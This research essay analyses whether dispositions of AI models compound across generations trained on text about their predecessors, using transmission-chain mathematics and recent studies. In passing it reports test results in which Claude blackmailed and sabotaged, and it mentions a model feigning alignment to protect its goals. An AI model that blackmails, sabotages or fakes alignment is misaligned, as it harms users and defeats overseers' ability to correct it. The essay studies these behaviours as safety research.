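Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, measured how much contrary fine-tuning it takes to override such documents. They invented a job in which a model assigns ships to trade routes, either by following a charter of rules or by maximising profit. They first trained GLM-4.5-Air on 190 million tokens about dispatchers who follow the charter, then on 8,192 examples in which following the charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed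 the charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit cut this to 13%. Both versions endorsed the charter about equally when questioned in conversation.

In the same study, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven rules out of fine-tuning. Training on documents about the charter raised compliance with these two rules from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller model. The benefit shrank when general descriptions replaced the documents that showed models following the two rules. If this holds more widely, an article that calls a model honest will influence a successor less than one that shows the model being honest.

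The best evidence for a lasting influence comes from *Teaching Claude Why*, in which Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic investigated the blackmail. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, so when a test gave the model tools and a dramatic situation, it fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI. In a related test of sabotage, the model behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude, together with stories about admirable AI, cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Gains from documents of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness.

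This shows that documents can improve behaviour where post-training leaves a gap. It doesn't show that bad stories caused the blackmail, since good examples might help whatever the cause. In the same study, a small, well-chosen post-training dataset reduced misaligned behaviour in three such tests from 22% to about 1%. It contained 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advised users about ethical dilemmas.

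Together, these studies support a narrower version of the objection. Post-training usually outweighs text about AI when it addresses a behaviour directly, but the text has more influence over behaviour that post-training doesn't address. The AI Futures Project allows for an exception when the text is about a named model, because a successor may identify with that model. In a reply to a reader on the project's blog, Scott Alexander grants another exception, that pretraining could outweigh alignment training if a model finished pretraining already able to pretend to be aligned in order to protect its goals.

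### The slope of the loop

Suppose that the chain does close, so that people write about each model and the next one trains on what they wrote. Let x be how often a model shows some behaviour, and let F be the function that gives the next model's rate:

next x = F(x).

At some level x*, the behaviour reproduces itself exactly. Near that level, F is approximately a straight line, so a small deviation from x* in one generation becomes

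next deviation = s × deviation,

where s is the slope of F at x*. In other words, s measures how much a small change in one model's conduct changes the next model's conduct. It is the same kind of slope that Perez and colleagues fitted to rewritten texts, but for one generation instead of 50.

After five generations, a deviation has been multiplied by s⁵. If s is 0.5, the factor is about 0.03, so a model that misbehaves 10 percentage points too often has almost no effect on its fifth successor. If s is 1.2, the factor is about 2.5, and the 10 points become 25. If s is negative, the deviation changes direction each generation. Complaints about a flattering model might lead to a cold one, and complaints about the cold one might lead to another that flatters. These swings die out if s is between 0 and −1 and grow if it is below −1.

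Bad stories about AI can make models worse even if s is 0. If people write the same stories whatever models do, the stories shift every generation by the same amount, and nothing builds up. When F is a straight line with a slope below 1, a permanent influence that adds 6 points in each generation raises the long-run level by

6 / (1 − s).

That is 6 points if s is 0 and 12 if s is 0.5. So the idea that fiction about evil AI produces misaligned AI is mainly a claim about the level where the chain settles. The slope can't be inferred from finding that the fiction has an effect.

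The slope is the product of two responses:

s = k × c.

Here k is how much the conduct portrayed in the training text changes when real conduct changes, and c is how much the next model's conduct changes when the portrayal does. Tice and colleagues do not calculate c, but their results allow a rough estimate. Changing the added documents from all showing good conduct to all showing bad conduct moves the portrayal by 100 points. After post-training, this change raised misaligned choices by 14 to 31 points, depending on when the model was trained on the documents, so c is about 0.14 to 0.31.

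In OpenAI's tests of conversation and independent action, c was close to 0. In the shipping task, it was above 0.8 when the fine-tuning examples fitted both motives, because models trained on profit-seeking documents chose profit 92% of the time. These values are averages over the whole range from 0% to 100%, so they can't exceed 1, but the response could be steeper over part of the range.

### From a model's conduct to what people write

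These experiments provide no value for k, because the researchers generated the documents themselves instead of collecting what people had written about a model. To estimate k, researchers would need to measure how several models behave in the same situations, then compare that behavior with what people wrote about each one. They would also have to separate those accounts from fiction and adjust for people writing more about popular models.

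The formula Navarro and colleagues used, which treats a learner's prior as a number of imagined earlier cases, gives a simple first model of an honest writer. Suppose a writer expects AI to misbehave in 30% of conversations and holds this view as firmly as if it rested on ten conversations. The writer then has ten real ones. If the AI misbehaves in none of them, the writer's estimate falls to 3/20, or 15%. If it misbehaves in two, the estimate falls to 5/20, or 25%. A 20-point difference in conduct changes the portrayal by 10 points, so k is 0.5.

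With c at 0.31, the upper estimate from Tice and colleagues, s is then about 0.16, so a deviation of 20 points would shrink to about 3 in the next generation. Writers of this kind always have k below 1 because they give some weight to what they already believed. They hold the chain near their own expectations, accurate or not.

Selective reporting can raise or lower k. If journalists write only about misconduct and can always find enough incidents to fill their articles, a model that misbehaves ten times as often as another will get the same coverage. In that case k is 0, even though the coverage makes both models look bad.

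The first appearance of a behaviour may have a much larger effect. Suppose, with invented numbers, that misconduct rises from 0% to 1% of conversations and the share of accounts that describe misconduct jumps from 20% to 60%. Then k is 40. If c is 0.2, s is 8, and the 1-point rise becomes 8 points in the next model. Growth at that rate can't continue, because the share of accounts can rise by only another 40 points, which would add at most 8 more points of misconduct. A few dramatic incidents could therefore make the loop unstable at first, but the chain would settle at a higher level of misconduct.

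A public account can also reach the next model through the developer, who reads it and changes the post-training. These changes tend to counter the reported behaviour. After its own research produced the blackmail findings, Anthropic revised its safety training, and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% on those tests. The more attention a bad behaviour attracts, the more reason a developer has to train against it. Developers may do less to counter behaviour that people write about but don't see as a fault, such as a particular tone.

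### When writers learn from the models

So far we have assumed that the writers' expectations stay fixed, as the convergence theorem requires of a prior. But people who write about AI also use it, which may change what they believe.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) present a mathematical model in which N − 1 people and one AI all try to estimate an unknown quantity. Each makes noisy measurements of it in every round. The AI also learns from the people's estimates, and the people learn from the AI's. The AI gives each person's reported confidence a weight of λ1, and each person gives the AI's reported confidence a weight of λ2.

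No one takes into account that the AI's estimate already contains the people's earlier ones, so the same evidence counts again and again. Whatever confidence the AI expresses comes back to it through N − 1 people, multiplied by

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2.

If this product is below 1, the recycled confidence fades and the group converges to the truth. If it is above 1, the recycled confidence grows exponentially, while fresh measurements accumulate only at a steady rate. Early errors then outweigh all later evidence, and the group becomes certain of a false value. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough to cause this.

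This threshold resembles s = 1 but concerns confidence. Above it, the group's error stays roughly where it was when the group became too confident to correct it, whereas a deviation in conduct would keep growing. In writing about AI, a mistaken view of how models behave could persist because human writing and model outputs keep confirming it. But people may protect themselves by trusting an AI less if they know it learned from a crowd, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking works against lock-in.

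Their simulations are less informative. One hundred simulated people discussed controversial opinions with a simulated authority that summarised everyone's views. Over 200 rounds, opinions converged on one extreme or the other. But GPT-4.1-Nano played every person and the authority, so the outcome may reflect that model's prompting prior more than any property of human groups.

Qiu and colleagues also analysed WildChat, a dataset of conversations between 167,062 people and versions of ChatGPT. They measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages. Over time, this variety fell among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of GPT-3.5. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of the three dates when the site switched to a newer version. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures indicated a loss of variety, but only two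 were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and do not claim to know why variety fell. Private messages to a chatbot also differ from published writing about AI.

### Languages that people and models make together

If people and models with different biases both shape the material, one side may influence the result more. *Shaping Shared Languages* (Kouwenhoven, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) tested this with an invented language and a picture-naming game like those of Kirby and colleagues. The study used 15 pairs of people, 15 pairs in which Llama 3 70B played both parts, and 15 pairs of one person and one model.

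Pairs of people, pairs of models and mixed pairs all learned to communicate. In the last round, pairs of people succeeded 80% of the time and mixed pairs 66%. Pairs of models used longer names than pairs of people and more often reused a name for different pictures. In their languages, 62% of names were unique, compared with 84% for pairs of people. The languages of mixed pairs were closer to the human pattern in the number of unique names, the length of names and the variety of their parts.

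Kouwenhoven and colleagues conclude that the model was more flexible than its human partner. This fits Navarro and colleagues' finding that learners with strong priors had more influence on the outcome of their chains. In chains that pass through human writing, people's expectations of AI might likewise outweigh a model's weak tendencies.

The game differs from such a chain in several ways. The same two players stayed together for four rounds, so no new learner had to learn the language from an earlier one. The model learned from its prompt, and the procedure overwrote a picture's old name during play, which may have made the model more flexible. The players could also see whether they had understood each other, and failure gave them a reason to change. Someone who publishes an article about AI gets no comparable signal about how a future model will respond to it.

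## The argument from chains to successive AI models, premise by premise

The theory of transmission chains gives a reason to expect some dispositions to grow from one AI model to the next, provided that five premises hold:

1. Successors learn much of their behaviour from text by or about their predecessors.
2. Successors share a prior.
3. That prior favours the disposition.
4. Nothing outside the chain resets the disposition.
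5. There are enough generations for the prior to take effect.

Under these conditions, each model should be a little closer than its predecessor to the behaviour the prior favours. The weakest premises are those about the shared prior and the number of generations. Even if all five premises hold, a chain of samplers moves only as far as the prior, so the disposition grows only if the first model shows it less than the prior predicts. This could be true of a model trained mostly on human writing, if people rarely write that way.

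The best evidence that successors learn from such text comes from Tice and colleagues, who found that documents about well-behaved AI reduced misaligned choices even after post-training. OpenAI's test with a larger model is the best evidence against it, because similar documents made little difference outside the original questions.

### How similar the successors' priors are

Griffiths and Kalish assume that all learners use the same learning and production algorithms, so the probability of moving from one hypothesis to another stays the same along the chain. AI developers change both algorithms. A new network architecture can make different patterns easy to learn, a new mix of pretraining data gives fine-tuning a different starting point, and new post-training changes how the model writes.

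There are also reasons to expect overlap. Developers generally train by gradient descent, draw on the same web archive and want their models to be helpful assistants. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, looked for common tendencies in 106 language models. They gave each model 150,000 queries based on the World Values Survey and scored the answers on ten values, such as achievement, tradition and security. They then compared the models with about 95,000 people, whom they had sorted into five types.

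Nine of the 12 closed-source models they list came closest to the rarest type, which covers 10.5% of people and scores high on stimulation, power and self-direction. But six of those nine are OpenAI models, and two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, matched different types.

Post-training can also push similar networks in different directions. In the same study, post-training moved the values of Qwen models almost directly towards the human average, but moved those of early Llama models in a noticeably different direction. Likewise, in the rewriting chains run by Perez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 shortened texts and the newer GPT-4o mini lengthened them.

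Priors that vary don't necessarily defeat the argument. Take learners who estimate the strength of a trait, and suppose that each one ends up at

new strength = 0.8 × previous strength + 0.2 × centre of its own prior.

The latest model's prior then has a weight of 20%, its predecessor's 16%, and the one before that 12.8%. If the priors vary at random around a common centre, the chain still moves toward that centre. The variance these differences cause in the chain is (1 − 0.8) / (1 + 0.8), or one ninth, of the variance among the priors, so the chain's typical deviation from the centre is a third of the priors'. The argument therefore needs successive priors to lean the same way on average, but not to be identical. A lasting change in how developers train models would still redirect the chain.

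### Learning from several models at once

Each learner in the convergence proof has one teacher, but a model trained on web text has many. *Iterated learning in populations of Bayesian agents* (Smith, 2009) studies samplers with more than one teacher. In its model, each generation is a very large population, and each utterance a learner hears may come from a different member of the previous generation. There are two languages, and speakers produce the wrong utterance 5% of the time. The table shows the final share of language 1 when both languages start out equally common.

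| Utterances per learner | One teacher, prior 0.6 | Several teachers, prior 0.6 | Several teachers, prior 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.998 | 0.997 |

When learners have several teachers, one language takes over because learners follow the majority more strongly than the evidence warrants. Suppose a learner hears two utterances of language 1 and one of language 2. A speaker of language 1 is 19 times as likely as a speaker of language 2 to produce all three, so a learner who assumes they came from a single source almost always adopts language 1. The more common language gains speakers, so the next generation hears it even more often.

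Which language wins also depends on the starting shares. With three utterances per learner and a prior of 0.6 for language 1, language 2 wins if language 1 starts with less than about 45% of speakers. In a version of the model with 27 languages, some languages with high or middling prior probability ended up rarer than those with the lowest.

If AI models learned this way, a disposition could spread because it was already common among the models writing on the web, even if the successors' prior was slightly against it. This would support the prediction that the disposition grows more common, but not the usual explanation for it. A company whose models wrote much of the web would have an advantage unrelated to how easy their dispositions are to learn.

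Smith regards one assumption as a serious limitation, that each learner must settle on a single language even when the data come from speakers of both. *Iterated Learning of Multiple Languages from Multiple Teachers* instead allows learners to acquire several. The formula that treats a prior as a and b imagined examples of two forms shows why this matters. If the first form has a share p in the population, a learner who hears n examples and can reproduce a mixture will use that form, on average, in a share of

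(a + n × p) / (a + b + n).

This settles at a / (a + b), the average under the prior, however many teachers there are, and no form takes over.

A pretrained language model resembles this second kind of learner, since it can reproduce a mixture of styles in roughly the proportions in its training data. Post-training may make it more like Smith's learners, because developers want an assistant with one consistent character. Whether the majority's disposition takes over may therefore depend on whether developers take that character from the corpus or choose it themselves.

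### When some learners have stronger priors

Navarro and colleagues show that a few learners with strong priors can determine the long-run outcome of a mixed chain. In one simulation, 95% of the learners had no preference about whether speakers follow a grammatical rule. The other 5% expected speakers to follow it, and held that expectation as strongly as if they had already heard 101 sentences, 100 of which followed the rule. On average, the learners expected about 52% of sentences to follow the rule, but in the long run almost 80% did. When the learners were maximisers instead of samplers, nearly all sentences followed it by the hundredth generation.

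The prior of a learner with no preference has the weight of only two imagined sentences, so the majority mostly repeat what they hear. Widening the bottleneck helps the minority because everyone else then follows the data more closely. By the formula above, the long-run share is 61% if each learner hears ten sentences and 78% if each hears a hundred. But more data also slows the chain, and from a start of 50%, the share reaches only about 60% after ten generations in both cases.

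Navarro and colleagues also simulated chains using people's answers. Before Australia's 2016 election, they asked 196 Americans and 124 students in Australia which of four politicians would become prime minister, after a friend who had been drinking suggested one. The Americans followed the suggestion 60% of the time. The Australians mostly chose Malcolm Turnbull (58% of their answers), regardless of the suggestion. In the simulated chains, Turnbull became the most common answer once Australians made up 10% to 20% of the chain. The Australians' strong prior reflected knowledge, so their influence made the chain better informed.

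The AI counterpart of the Australians would be a model whose post-training overrides most of what it learned from the web. Its habits would enter the shared corpus but change little in response to it, and models that imitate the corpus more closely would pick them up. Honesty could spread this way as easily as flattery. A disposition can therefore grow without a shared prior, but the direction of change is then hard to forecast. When equally firm learners had opposite biases, the average barely changed. In another simulation, mixing learners distorted their preference for categories of unequal size but had little effect on how often they grouped similar objects together.

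### Whether the prior favours the disposition and anything resets it

The strongest evidence that a prior can favour an unwanted tendency comes from Proskurina and colleagues. The gender gap in their models grew even when every generation restarted from the original weights. By contrast, most of the traits that Roe and colleagues planted faded or stayed level, as one would expect if those traits came from the seed rather than the prior.

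Resets may be incomplete, since including a fixed share of human text lowers the level of bias at which a chain settles but doesn't remove it. But developers can intervene directly, as Anthropic did after its blackmail findings.

The positive tone that Dolezal and colleagues found on AI-written sites is more likely than blackmail to grow from one model to the next, because developers have less reason to train against it.

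### How many generations it would take

The second eigenvalue, λ2, is the share of a chain's distance from its long-run state that remains after each generation. When λ2 is 0.8, half the distance is gone after log 0.5 / log 0.8 ≈ 3.1 generations. The table uses the same rule for other values of λ2. "Distance covered" means how far a chain has moved from the behaviour in the original human text towards the level the prior favours.

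| λ2 | Generations to halve the distance | Distance covered by the first model | Distance covered by the fifth model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 50% | 97% | 47 points |
| 0.8 | 3.1 | 20% | 67% | 47 points |
| 0.95 | 13.5 | 5% | 23% | 18 points |
| 0.99 | 69 | 1% | 5% | 4 points |

Only the last column depends on a chain. If successors learn faithfully from their predecessors' text, λ2 is close to 1 and the prior takes many generations to have much effect. If they learn loosely, the prior dominates almost at once, so the first model already shows most of the disposition and its successors can add little. Over five generations, the chain therefore matters most when λ2 is between these extremes. Nobody has measured λ2 for the dispositions of pretrained models.

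The number of releases overstates the number of generations on the web. Meta released Llama-7B in February 2023, Llama 2 in July 2023 and Llama 3.1 in mid-2024. If one model's text takes a year or more to reach another's training data through the web, there was time for at most three or four generations between ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and October 2026. Four generations would cover 59% of the distance if λ2 is 0.8, and 19% if it is 0.95.

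Post-training can be faster, because a developer can go through several rounds of model-written data before a single release. This makes the number of rounds less of an obstacle for the argument, but it also gives the developer more chances to test and correct the model.

Old text slows the chain much more than these figures suggest, because they assume that each model learns only from its immediate predecessor. Suppose instead that the human text stays in the corpus, each model adds an equal amount, and each successor trains on all of it. If every learner keeps 80% of the difference between its corpus and the centre of its prior, learner t retains

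0.8 × (1.8 / 2) × (2.8 / 3) × … × ((t − 0.2) / t)

of the original difference, or just 0.8 for the first learner. Half of the difference is gone after 15 generations instead of three, and three quarters after about 480 instead of about six. The slowdown would be smaller if each model added more text than the last, as the growing share of AI text on the web suggests. It would also be smaller if developers favoured recent pages.

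### Evidence from released model families

Zhang and colleagues compared successive models in three families: GPT-2 to GPT-5, Qwen-7B to Qwen3-8B, and Llama-7B to Llama 3.1-8B. In plots of the models' values, later models' answers formed tighter clusters. A chain settling into the state favoured by its prior might produce the same pattern. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to larger-scale pretraining and updates to the models' weights, and do not test whether any model learned from its predecessor.

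A tighter cluster means that one model answers more consistently. It doesn't show that successive models are approaching the same values, and Zhang and colleagues report that successive releases within a family have divergent value profiles. Recent GPT models also didn't tighten steadily in their data, where the spread of answers rose from 0.099 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 0.116 for GPT-4o and 0.150 for GPT-5.

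The tightening that did occur has other plausible causes. GPT-5, unlike GPT-2, was post-trained as an assistant. When Zhang and colleagues compared models from the same generation before and after such training, the trained versions had tighter clusters in all three cases they show. Post-training can therefore tighten clusters without any text from a predecessor. Llama-7B and Llama 2 also appeared within eight months of ChatGPT's release, too early for either to have learned from much chatbot text on the web.

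In each family, scale, data and training changed together from release to release, and the amount of AI text available for training also grew. Any of these changes would correlate with the tightening equally well. Studying more families would not solve this problem if their developers made the same changes at the same time. To attribute the tightening to a chain, researchers would need two models that differ only in how much of their predecessors' text they learned from. The released families in the study don't include such a pair.

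Similarity between different companies' models is just as hard to interpret. The models may have learned from one another's text, or their developers may have used the same human sources or rewarded the same kind of answer.

### A successor with a new architecture

Successive models form a chain only if the later model's training corpus contains text that the earlier model wrote or text about it. Suppose a developer replaces a model with one that has a new architecture, but trains it on the same corpus that its predecessor learned from. These two models don't form a chain, and any resemblance between them comes from the shared data.

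As an invented example, suppose a disposition appears in 20% of relevant passages in human text, and the old architecture's prior is centred on 40%. If each model moves 80% of the way from the centre of its prior to the rate in its data, the argument predicts that the first model will show the disposition 24% of the time.

| Successor's architecture | Centre of its prior | Trained on the human text | Trained on the first model's text |
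|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 40% | 24% | 27.2% |
| New | 10% | 18% | 21.2% |

The successor shows the disposition 3.2 points more often than it would have after training on the human text, so it inherits something from its predecessor. But the disposition falls from 24% in the predecessor to 21.2% in the successor. The first premise holds, because the successor learned from its predecessor's text, but the successor's prior no longer favours the disposition.

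If the prior's preference came instead from something both architectures share, such as gradient descent or a general advantage for simple rules, the centre would stay at 40% and the disposition would grow as before. A forecast for a new architecture therefore depends on where the preference comes from, and researchers cannot learn this from chains built from a single architecture.

### The experiment that would decide

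Each existing experiment covers part of what is needed. Gerstgrasser and colleagues pretrained chains of small models from random weights but measured prediction error instead of dispositions. Tice and colleagues measured how pretrained models chose to act, but trained only one generation.

A decisive experiment would combine the two. Researchers could take human text from before 2022 and edit it into two versions, one in which assistants often flatter people and one in which they rarely do. They would train a first model on each version. To avoid circular reasoning, they would measure the prior before running any chain, by counting how many examples each architecture needs to learn flattery and how many to learn frankness.

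Each first model would then start four series of six models, all pretrained from new random weights:

- **Chain:** each model trains on text written by its immediate predecessor.
- **Repeated first link:** each model trains on the same amount of new text written by the first model.
- **Human text:** each model trains on the edited human text, but the models become larger and receive more post-training, as released models have.
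- **Changed architecture:** this is the same as the chain, except that the fourth model has a new architecture with a different measured prior.

Apart from these planned changes, the models would have the same size, amount of data, sampling settings and post-training. Every series would need several independent runs to distinguish a shared prior from sampling drift.

| Explanation | Chains that start with much and little flattery | Chain compared with repeated first link | After the change of architecture |
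|---|---|---|---|
| A shared prior | Approach the same level | Chain moves further towards the prior | Chain turns towards the new prior |
| A lasting seed | Stay apart | Little difference | Little change |
| Sampling drift | Spread out in no common direction | Chain varies more between runs | No consistent change |

The comparison with the repeated first link is essential because training on any model's text may change the successor once. Only a difference between the chain and the repeated first link would show that the change builds up over generations. The series trained on human text tests the rival explanation for the released families, that larger models and more post-training produced the tighter clusters. That explanation would be enough if the later models in this series also gave more consistent answers.

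The effect may be hard to detect unless model-written text replaces the whole corpus. With the invented numbers for the old architecture, the sixth model in a chain with full replacement would show the disposition 34.8% of the time, compared with 27.2% in the series that repeats the first link. If only 30% of each corpus were model-written and the rest human, the chain would level off at 25.3%, compared with 25.0%. Full replacement would therefore test the mechanism most clearly, but a second version with a realistic share of AI text would be needed to find out whether the effect is large enough to matter.
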